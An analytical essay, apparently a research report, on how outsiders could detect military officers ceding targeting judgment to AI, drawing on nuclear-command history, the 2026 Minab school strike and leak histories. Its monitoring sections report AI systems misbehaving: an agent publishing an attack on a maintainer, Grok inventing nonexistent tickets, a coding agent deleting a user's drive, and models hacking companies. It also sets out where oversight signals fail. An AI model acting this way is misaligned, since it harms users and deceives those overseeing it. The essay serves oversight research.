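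Before June 1980, the duty officer in Nebraska had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of a missile attack. A person was involved in the decision, but the rule left him little to decide. After that, under most conditions, he had to compare the warning sources before alerting the bombers. NORAD had also kept no records before the June incidents of how often its equipment sent out false information, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three times a year. Without records, nobody could tell whether officers were becoming more or less careful. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said of the 1979 alarm that he was disturbed by the "complacency" with which people handled such events.

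The investigation led NORAD to add a display of its outgoing messages and change their format. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* notes that NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, so that test data would not get into the live system again. But the public version of Hart and Goldwater's report leaves out another false warning, on May 28, that lasted six seconds and led to no action. Defense Secretary Harold Brown mentioned it in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Outsiders did not know about it until the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* published the memo decades later.

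Fighters took off in November and bomber crews ran to their planes in June, so hundreds of people knew that something had happened and when, but the May warning disappeared before anyone acted on it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also changed how it would decide to use nuclear weapons, and hid the change well. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to most later accounts, the leaders would activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the military command failed, the decision would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

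Blair first described the system publicly in the New York Times in October 1993. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and people who knew about the system were more willing to talk. Accounts still differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. In the best-supported account, the system had officers in the bunker, and Soviet designers considered a system without them but did not adopt it.

Like predelegation, Perimeter was a deliberate choice, but it came closer to the AI case because sensors would have signaled to the officers when the conditions for firing had been met. If those officers had been trained just to obey the signals, the sensors would in effect have determined whether the missiles were fired. Satellites could photograph and count the silos, but they could not show what the officers in the bunker would do.

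### What an inspector could look for

These cases came to light at different speeds. Holifield's group found the loaded planes about five months after the alert began, and reporters learned of the 1979 alarm almost at once. Predelegation first appeared in print after roughly 25 years, and Blair published his claim about the zeros in 2004, 27 years after the Air Force had replaced the panels. Perimeter became public after about eight years, once the Soviet government had fallen. Changes that put something visible on a runway or in the air came out much sooner than those that altered only who could decide. This pattern rests on a handful of cases and leaves out any changes that are still secret, but AI drift clearly belongs with the changes that took longer to emerge.

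Officials can count nuclear weapons, guard them and put locks on them, but they have no comparable object to inspect when officers let software take over their judgment. A legislator who toured a targeting headquarters before and after that change would notice only that the same officers were working faster at the same screens.

Targeting software can be easier to oversee than a guarded bomb, though. Nobody ever tried to take the planes, so there was no record of how well the soldier on the runway would have resisted the pilots. Officers who use AI can leave a record of every decision, and a committee with those logs and an independent audit of them could learn more than Holifield could by touring a base.

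Agnew's lock worked because the people next to the bomb did not have the code. Testing officers with planted errors depends on the same kind of secrecy. If the unit's own commander chose the errors and could tell his staff what to expect, they would catch every one, and the test would provide about as little protection as a code of all zeros.

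## The Minab school strike: learning AI's role in a wartime attack

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using AI heavily to help choose targets, so the strike is a recent test of what outsiders can find out about military AI during a war. Within a week, outsiders knew who had probably fired the missile. They didn't learn until nearly seven months after the strike that officials thought overreliance on AI had contributed to it, and they still don't know what the AI did.

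### The weapon, the building and the victims

The U.S. and Iranian governments both withheld information. Iran shut down the internet on the first day, kept most foreign journalists out and reportedly detained people who tried to talk to foreign media, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in July. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would say only that the Pentagon was investigating.

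Video and satellite images let outsiders investigate the strike without relying on either government. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that weapons analysts had identified a Tomahawk cruise missile from footage of the attack. Iran has no Tomahawks, but President Trump first blamed Iran, and in July he suggested without evidence that images of the missile's fragments might be AI-generated. Satellite images also showed that the school had once belonged to a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base but had since been walled off and given a separate entrance. In September, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself and hadn't just missed the base, though that doesn't mean they knew it was a school.

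Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months going through open sources and named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. It puts the total between 157 and 168, and the higher number matches what Iranian state media reported soon after the strike. House Democrats cited at least 175 deaths in March, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The Airwars count is the best supported because it is based on named victims and nearly matches the prosecutor's figure.

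### Maven and Claude

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. Democracy Now! reported that Google left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and that the data company Palantir took over. Officers now use Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The software can suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, including what fuel and munitions to use.

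Several more people normally work on a target before anyone fires at it. One specialist matches it with an available weapon, and a lawyer tells the commander what the strike's consequences might be. Planners then add it to the war plan, which operations staff turn into orders for particular units. Defense One (2026) reported that Maven speeds up at least some of this work, although Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, said AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days.

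Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents. All three could be describing the same software, since an officer in a hurry may treat a point of interest as a target. To check this, an outsider would need to know what the software displayed and what the officer did next.

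Outsiders also can't tell from published figures how carefully officers checked the targets. On April 8 the White House said that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The number of officers checking targets isn't public. Ten officers working ten-hour shifts would have had less than 18 minutes for each target, while fifty would have had almost an hour and a half. The calculation also leaves out any checks made before the war, and the Minab site had probably been on Central Command's list for years. By July the command had stopped announcing how many sites it hit each day, so outsiders no longer had the target counts needed for even this rough estimate.

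### How the school stayed on the target list

Nearly everything the public knows about why American forces aimed at the school came from insiders. On March 5 Reuters reported that an internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On March 11 the New York Times reported that Central Command had taken the coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as part of the base. Reporters got these stories even though nearly every major outlet had given up its Pentagon passes the previous autumn.

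A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the base at Minab was a fixed site it had known about for years. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake because it can take in far more information than people can.

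Later leaks weakened that argument. By July, reporters had learned that an analyst noted in 2019, seven years before the strike, that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database used for developing targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database, according to press reports summarized in a July 13 letter from 25 Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Better image analysis would not have helped if the result had ended up in the same unconnected tool.

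CNN also reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If so, part of the failure was that commanders ignored a computer's warning, rather than that they trusted a computer too much.

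### What members of Congress asked

Some legislators suspected early on that AI might have been involved. On March 12 more than 120 House Democrats, led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), wrote to Hegseth to ask what part AI played in selecting targets, whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. They wanted answers by March 20.

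These were sensible questions, but a truthful yes to the last one would have told the members almost nothing. Cooper had already said publicly that humans would always make the final decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. To detect overreliance, the members needed to ask how long the check took, what evidence the officer looked at, and how often the same staff rejected other targets. Hegseth's office had already referred reporters' questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

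Central Command received the investigator's findings in April. The Pentagon had chosen a general from outside the command to make the inquiry independent, but the command, which had carried out the strike, then held on to the report. On May 19 Cooper said the investigation was coming to an end. In June senators from both parties put a provision in the annual defence bill that, if enacted, would stop Hegseth from spending more than 25 percent of his travel funds until he submitted the unredacted investigation, according to Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

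In their July letter, the 25 senators gave the Pentagon a week to provide the full report and an unclassified version. They also asked for a briefing and a plan to prevent a similar strike. On July 24 one of them, Kaine (2026), was still asking where the report was and who had to sign it. He also asked what formal procedures analysts have for raising concerns about a target. The Pentagon could probably answer that last question in public without revealing anything about a current operation.

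Congress and the press were pursuing an unusually conspicuous mistake. The Intercept (2026) reported that Cooper told senators in May that Central Command had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Yet by mid-March the House Democrats had cited reports of more than 1,000 civilian deaths from American and Israeli attacks. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported that in September the UN's experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, one on the school and the other on a sports centre in Lamerd. If a missile had killed three people in a house, outsiders would probably have learned far less about how the target was checked than they did about the school.

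### What "overreliance on AI" could mean

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased investigation had cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarized the story in a newsletter hostile to the administration. Its headline overstates the story, because the officials listed AI as one of several causes.

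This can be true even if Albergotti's sources were right. People left a false entry in the database, and other people may then have trusted the software too much to check it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) had similarly argued in July that AI could have made existing failures worse without creating the faulty intelligence. But American forces have made such mistakes without any reported help from AI. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with earlier mistaken strikes, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people.

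"Overreliance" is also vague. Officers may have approved what Maven recommended without looking closely. The software may instead have helped planners produce targets faster than anyone could check them, as Defense One suspected in March. Or leaders may have cut the staff who used to do the checking because they expected software to replace them, which would be a deliberate choice to delegate rather than a gradual loss of control.

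Hegseth cut staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. This doesn't show whether anyone expected AI to make up for the missing staff.

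Nothing reported about Minab shows an AI system escaping human direction. People kept the target list, approved the strike and fired the missile. The case involves an error and possibly overreliance, but it can't establish a drift away from human control, because drift happens over time and the strike came on the first day of the war. To look for drift, an investigator would have to compare how officers checked targets that day, in earlier operations and several months later. Minab is better evidence of how much outsiders can learn and how soon they can learn it.

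| What outsiders learned | When it became public | Days after the strike | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US forces had probably fired the missile | March 5 | 5 | Insiders familiar with the first inquiry |
| The target data were out of date | March 11 | 11 | Insiders familiar with the first inquiry |
| The missile was a Tomahawk | By March 12 | 12 or fewer | Outside analysts, from video |
| An analyst had noted the school in 2019, and commanders had bypassed warnings | By July 13 | 135 or fewer | Insiders |
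| Officials cited overreliance on AI | By September 20 | 204 or fewer | Officials involved in the investigation |
| What Maven displayed about the school, and how long anyone spent checking it | Apparently not public by December 5 | At least 280 | Nobody yet; the officers and any surviving logs could |

Anyone with the footage could look for signs of a Tomahawk, but only insiders could say how long an officer spent checking the school. A blind audit of the target list might have caught the error before the war if the auditors had looked beyond the military's database.

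### Reasons for the delay

Some of the secrecy had an obvious military purpose. In July, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they had stopped giving daily strike counts, and sometimes did not disclose injuries to American troops, because the information could help Iran aim its missiles and drones. This concern was reasonable, since thousands of Americans were stationed at bases within range. The Minab report might also describe weaknesses in the targeting databases that an enemy could exploit. The senators had allowed for this by asking for an unclassified version as well as the full one.

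Officials also had a plausible reason to take longer than usual. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. But the mistakes behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several agencies. A US official told Cohen that Central Command needed to examine those mistakes further after it received the findings in April.

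Other evidence suggests that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. After a noteworthy strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. They finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. But by early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant images and intelligence.

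According to Cohen's sources, leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want a repeat of 2025, when the agency's review of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success and the agency's director was later fired. The US official disputed this explanation and said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. Another source said both could have happened at once.

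Secrecy also kept useful information from other insiders. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what service members had told the investigators, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the interviews to avoid another mistake. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and the command were using classification powers meant for highly sensitive information to withhold basic planning details from other parts of the military. One source said they had never seen those powers used on such material.

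According to Crust News, a partisan outlet, Bloomberg reported on October 15 that the Minab report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. The date of an election doesn't affect whether a document would help Iran, so if Bloomberg's account is right, the delay was at least partly political. But the report had apparently still not come out by early December, so the election was probably not the only reason.

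## How secrets come out, and how late

Insiders supplied most of what the public knows about Minab, and they began talking within a week. This supports the best reply to the argument about wartime secrecy, that big secrets leak. A large program employs thousands of people, rivals spy on it, and it often leaves physical traces that outsiders can measure. To keep such a program secret, a government would have to block all of these routes for years, and few have managed it. But the routes work much better for some kinds of secret than for others, and most are slow.

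### Leaks

Even the atomic bomb project leaked often. From September 1943, its security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or other leakage, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, a Federation of American Scientists post about a newly declassified volume of the project's official history. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

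Wellerstein considers a story in the Cleveland Press the worst press leak of all. In March 1944 the columnist John Raper, back from a vacation in New Mexico, described a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos. He named Oppenheimer as its head and repeated local talk of tremendous explosions and a rumour about a beam that could stop the engines of German planes. Groves blocked follow-up stories and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

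Americans did not learn from these leaks that their government was building an atomic bomb. Each leak revealed only a fragment, and hardly anyone who heard one had a reason to look for the others. The director of a school that had once occupied the Los Alamos site told the army that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project, but that people lost interest after several months without learning more. Legislators who have known for years that the army uses AI to help choose targets could lose interest too.

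A secret can leak badly to foreign spies and still not reach the people who could hold officials to account. Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that the Manhattan Project's internal history was wrong to claim in 1944 that its agents had kept foreign spies from getting any substantial information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before most members of Congress learned that the bomb existed.

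The Pentagon Papers had more effect because somebody had already put the fragments together. In 1967 McNamara, still defence secretary, ordered a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Its roughly 7,000 pages showed that several administrations had misled the public. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on it, began copying it in October 1969. He offered it to members of Congress, including the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but they would not release it. The New York Times began publishing it on June 13, 1971. The government got a court to halt publication, and on June 30 the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three.

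Ellsberg had also copied files on nuclear command, including some commanders' advance authority to use the weapons, and he planned to release them later. His brother hid the files at a town dump, but a storm hit it and they never recovered them.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave reporters thousands of documents. The first story, on June 5, was about a secret court order, a few pages long, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, had known about the bulk collection for years but could only hint at it. In 2011 he warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act. In March 2013 he asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans.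 The director answered no, and Wyden could not contradict him without revealing classified information.

Ellsberg and Snowden both leaked documents that recorded officials' decisions. AI systems would slip from human control without any such decision, so an officer who wanted to expose the problem could copy only the approval logs, which are thousands of routine, timestamped entries.

Someone who leaks a whole database can reveal a pattern that she never saw herself. In 2010 WikiLeaks published nearly 392,000 US Army field reports from Iraq that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had copied. Most were routine. Iraq Body Count, a group that tracks civilian deaths, compared the reports with its own records and estimated that they contained about 15,000 deaths it had not known about. But a leaker would have to take a great risk over records that don't look scandalous. Manning was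 sentenced to 35 years in prison and served about seven before President Barack Obama shortened her sentence.

People keep secrets out of loyalty as well as fear of punishment. The Manhattan Project's official history credited its security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, according to FAS. People probably leak less during a war they believe in, and the Vietnam War was already unpopular when Ellsberg began copying the Pentagon Papers.

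### What rivals can work out

Foreign governments also try to discover what an army is hiding, and they don't need its permission. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, looked for new work on nuclear physics in American journals and found none. He concluded that the Americans had a secret nuclear project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start one too.

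Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew what to expect in the journals. Splitting uranium had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and its leading researchers were unlikely to have all lost interest at once.

Flyorov's letter may have mattered less than the story suggests. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly set up a bomb program in response, but the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. A New York Review of Books piece on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb also leaves open whether the letter would have made a difference by itself.

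Moscow already had better information from its spies. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway says that a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible arrived there in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project only in September 1942, after further reports about German work. Even a government that badly wanted the secret took almost a year to act after getting it in writing.

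A rival could test for AI drift. Iranian forces, for example, could set out similar decoys every month and count how many the Americans hit. If the share kept rising, either the software was getting worse or officers were checking its recommendations less carefully. But Iran would have a good reason to say nothing and build more decoys. If Iran did announce the result, few Americans would believe it, just as Groves dismissed true Japanese reports of radiation sickness in 1945.

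Outsiders at home can also learn something from missing information. Anyone following Central Command's daily strike counts could see when they stopped. A legislator can then ask why they stopped, but she can't infer the reason from their absence.

### Fallout and baby teeth

Nuclear tests were hard to keep secret because the fallout landed on people who didn't work for the government. On March 1, 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its force was equal to about 15 million tons of TNT, roughly two and a half times what its designers had expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands. On March 11 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had moved 236 islanders and 28 Americans as a precaution, that none of them had burns and that all were well. Three days later a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, came home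 with 23 sick men and radioactive ash on board. A Tokyo newspaper broke the story on March 16.

The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that chemicals in the burnt coral had caused the crew's sores, and that the boat must have been inside the danger zone. But Japanese scientists tested the ash and found uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons strike ordinary uranium. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out from their data that much of the bomb's power came from splitting ordinary uranium, which made the bomb far dirtier than outsiders had realized.

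In St. Louis, scientists and residents measured a slower effect of the tests. Cows ate grass with fallout on it, and children drank the milk. Strontium-90 in the fallout behaves like calcium in the body and collects in teeth and bones. From December 1958, the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and it eventually collected about 300,000. A tooth absorbs most of its strontium while it is forming, so the researchers could measure what a child born in 1951 had taken in years before the survey began. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born in the early 1950s. Later work found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950.

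Officials had often played down the danger, but the teeth gave parents and the rest of the public evidence that did not depend on the government. A physician from the St. Louis group testified to the Senate in August 1963, while it was considering a treaty to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Senate approved the treaty that September, though the Cuban missile crisis and several years of negotiations probably did more than the teeth to bring it about.

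A physical trace can expose a secret only if someone measures it in time. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington state, which made plutonium, released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment called the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to practise tracking Soviet plutonium plants from the air. People living downwind didn't know there was anything to measure. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so less than a thousandth was left after three months.

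AI systems slipping from human control would leave no physical trace like the strontium from nuclear tests. The closest equivalent would be the record of what an army hits. A group such as Airwars could work out each month what share of strikes landed on schools, clinics or other plainly civilian buildings, and see whether it rose. A rise might reveal that something was going wrong, but the mix of targets also changes during a war, and old maps could raise the share as easily as careless officers could. If the software were very accurate, officers could stop checking it altogether and the share might even fall.

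### Looking for AI that is out of control

A British group's Loss of Control Observatory collects posts in which people share evidence of AI systems misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. The researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with misbehaviour or an alarmed reaction, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. They found 3,391,950 such posts from five months. A cheap language model discarded about 95 percent of them. A more capable model then gave each of the remaining 183,420 a score out of 9 for how clearly it showed an AI system acting against its user's wishes, hiding what it was doing, or both. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and removing duplicates left the 698 incidents that Bollinger and colleagues cite.

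The count rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think this may reflect more misbehaviour or wider use of AI agents, but acknowledge that people may just be posting better evidence.

Most of the 698 incidents were minor, with 516 scoring 5, one scoring 8 and none scoring 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer who maintains a popular software library rejected an AI agent's proposed change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

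The Observatory logged 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called the July figure a record, but the researchers had counted 319 in the month to March 12, so the counting method may have changed. June may also have been unusually quiet, since the 2026 total of 1,664 would average about 240 a month if that total covers January to July.

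These counts show that ordinary users can expose AI systems that disobey them. Drift is harder to catch this way because it may leave no strange conversation to post. The system may be doing exactly what its instructions say while the officers in charge approve everything without looking.

Bollinger and colleagues looked for other signs in a twelve-week project that ended in June 2026. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed their 14 experts on condition of anonymity, and adapted a model that security analysts use to profile hackers. They imagined two kinds of case. In one, an AI agent escapes from its developer and gathers money and computing power. In the other, which they call institutional compromise, an organisation deliberately installs an AI system that gradually goes beyond what anybody intended.

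Their example of institutional compromise is a defence ministry that uses AI to manage supplies. The system reroutes deliveries according to its own estimates of threats and gives convincing explanations when anyone questions it. After six months, staff can hardly override it without disrupting the ministry's work. They discover how much has changed when units at the front run short of supplies during a war.

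This is close to AI drift. The table gives the study's ratings for six of its twelve signs, and the last column applies them to a classified military network.

| Sign | Ease of collecting | Value as evidence | What outsiders could see on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post online | High | High | Almost nothing, because staff may not post them |
| A system doing far more than its task requires | High | High | Only effects outside the network |
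| Internet traffic to the companies that run leading models | Medium | High | Nothing, if the model runs inside the network |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High | Something, if the system gets out |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings | High | Medium | The unclassified part |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate | Almost nothing |

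The experts had the most confidence in watching internet traffic, which one cybersecurity director called the most reliable strategy available. Only a few companies run the most capable models, and an agent that relies on one of these models has to contact the company's servers for every step of its reasoning. But leading models also run on the Pentagon's own classified networks, where outsiders can't watch the traffic.

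In their summary, Bollinger and colleagues say that outsiders could use the three methods they prefer to notice systems drifting beyond the limits their operators believe are in place, without help from companies or security agencies. But in their analysis of institutional compromise, they conclude that open sources are unlikely to catch it directly. The organisation has authorized everything the system does, so there is no break-in to detect, and there may never be a single incident to investigate. The most telling evidence, such as whether the system's recommendations still match what commanders want, stays inside the organisation.

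Outsiders could still notice that a ministry was buying from fewer suppliers or advertising fewer safety jobs, or that its officials had started saying "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted". A reporter could reasonably ask about these changes, but she couldn't tell from them whether anyone was still checking the targets.

Sometimes an organisation doesn't know about an incident until it searches its own records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) notes that Google announced on September 18 that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands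 of episodes, according to an Axios story quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

The companies could look back like this only because they had kept records, which can preserve information nobody wanted at the time. An inspector can use a headquarters' approval logs to discover, years later, when officers began rushing approvals. But if the headquarters has deleted those logs to save space, even an inspector with security clearance and unlimited time could not reconstruct what happened.

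### Four long delays

Secrets have often taken a very long time to come out. In each of the four cases below, officials hid an action or a mistake that outsiders would have wanted to stop or correct.

| Secret | Began | Revealed | Delay | Who revealed it | Was correction still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bombing of Cambodia | March 1969 | July 1973 | 4 years | Hal Knight, a former Air Force major | Partly. The secret raids had ended in 1970, but open bombing continued until August 1973 |
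| NSA errors about the Tonkin Gulf | August 1964 | October 2005 | 41 years | The New York Times, reporting the work of an NSA historian | No. The war had ended 30 years earlier |
| Hanford's Green Run | December 1949 | February 1986 | 36 years | The Energy Department, under pressure from local residents and reporters | Not for the exposure, though doctors could still look for illness |
| Bulk collection of phone records under court orders | May 2006 | June 2013 | 7 years | Edward Snowden | Yes. Congress ended it in 2015 |

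Knight had worked at a radar station in South Vietnam that guided American bombers. On some nights he received new coordinates for targets in Cambodia, and afterwards he burned the records and reported that the planes had bombed South Vietnam. He wrote to a senator and testified in July 1973. Congress had voted two weeks earlier to cut off money for the bombing from August 15. His testimony did help supporters of a law limiting the president's power to wage war, and Congress passed it that November.

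The Tonkin Gulf case most resembles AI drift because senior officials were misled too. On August 4, 1964, the navy reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for the second time in three days. On August 7, Congress gave President Johnson broad authority to use force. The second attack never happened. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok concluded that agency staff had misread intercepted messages and then covered up the mistakes by selecting evidence that fitted. He found no sign that they had done so to please the White House. Johnson's advisers relied on the agency's reports and couldn't easily check the original messages.

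Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in the early 2000s. The Times reported that officials had resisted releasing it, partly because they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence used to justify the invasion of Iraq. The public learned of the error several years after an insider had found it.

Newspapers reported the outline of two of these secrets much earlier. In May 1969, The New York Times reported raids in Cambodia that had begun less than two months before, and in May 2006, USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting phone records from several companies. Neither story had much effect, because officials would not confirm it and readers had no documents. The table therefore shows when outsiders got enough evidence to act on, which is often later than when they first had reason to be suspicious.

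Four cases can't show how long secrets usually last. The table omits every secret that nobody has revealed, and those may include the longest delays. Something a government began hiding in 2006 that takes 41 years to come out won't appear in a table like this until 2047. On the other hand, these cases are famous partly because they took so long. Many secrets come out in days or months (officials' concern about AI at Minab took nearly seven months), and people soon forget they were ever secret.

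### When late is too late

AI can change a great deal in less time than these secrets took to come out. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at first met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. If officers had started to neglect their checks in October 2025, the public would hear about it in early 2030 if the news took as long to come out as the bombing of Cambodia did, and in 2067 if it took as long as the Tonkin Gulf secret.

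By then the army would have replaced the software many times. An investigation of the old model might be out of date, but the officers' habits could easily have carried over to its replacements. The index doesn't measure those habits, so it can't show how fast drift happens, though it does show how quickly an army might find new work to hand to AI. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the systems can do.

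Any delay in disclosure matters to people who die in the meantime because nobody checked a target. But it affects human control of AI systems only if the drift away from control becomes harder to reverse while it stays secret. Otherwise, Congress could still correct the problem after a late disclosure.

The phone records program suggests that a secret program can still be stopped when it is discovered late. Congress ended it nine years after the court first approved it, and the NSA could simply stop collecting. An oversight board had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, so the agency lost little by stopping. A headquarters would find it much harder to stop using software that it needed every day to find its targets.

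*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates severe losses of control that people could still contain from permanent ones. In the Observatory's cases, users could usually repair the damage because programmers keep backups and old versions of their code. There were exceptions, such as a coding agent that deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. An army can't back up its officers' skills the way it can back up its software.

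Those skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, and the study did not measure how long the doctors would need to recover their skills. Choosing targets is also different work, usually done in teams.

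The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that an armed force can give up a particular model within months. But officials replaced Claude with other AI models, so nobody learned whether the staff could have done the work without AI.
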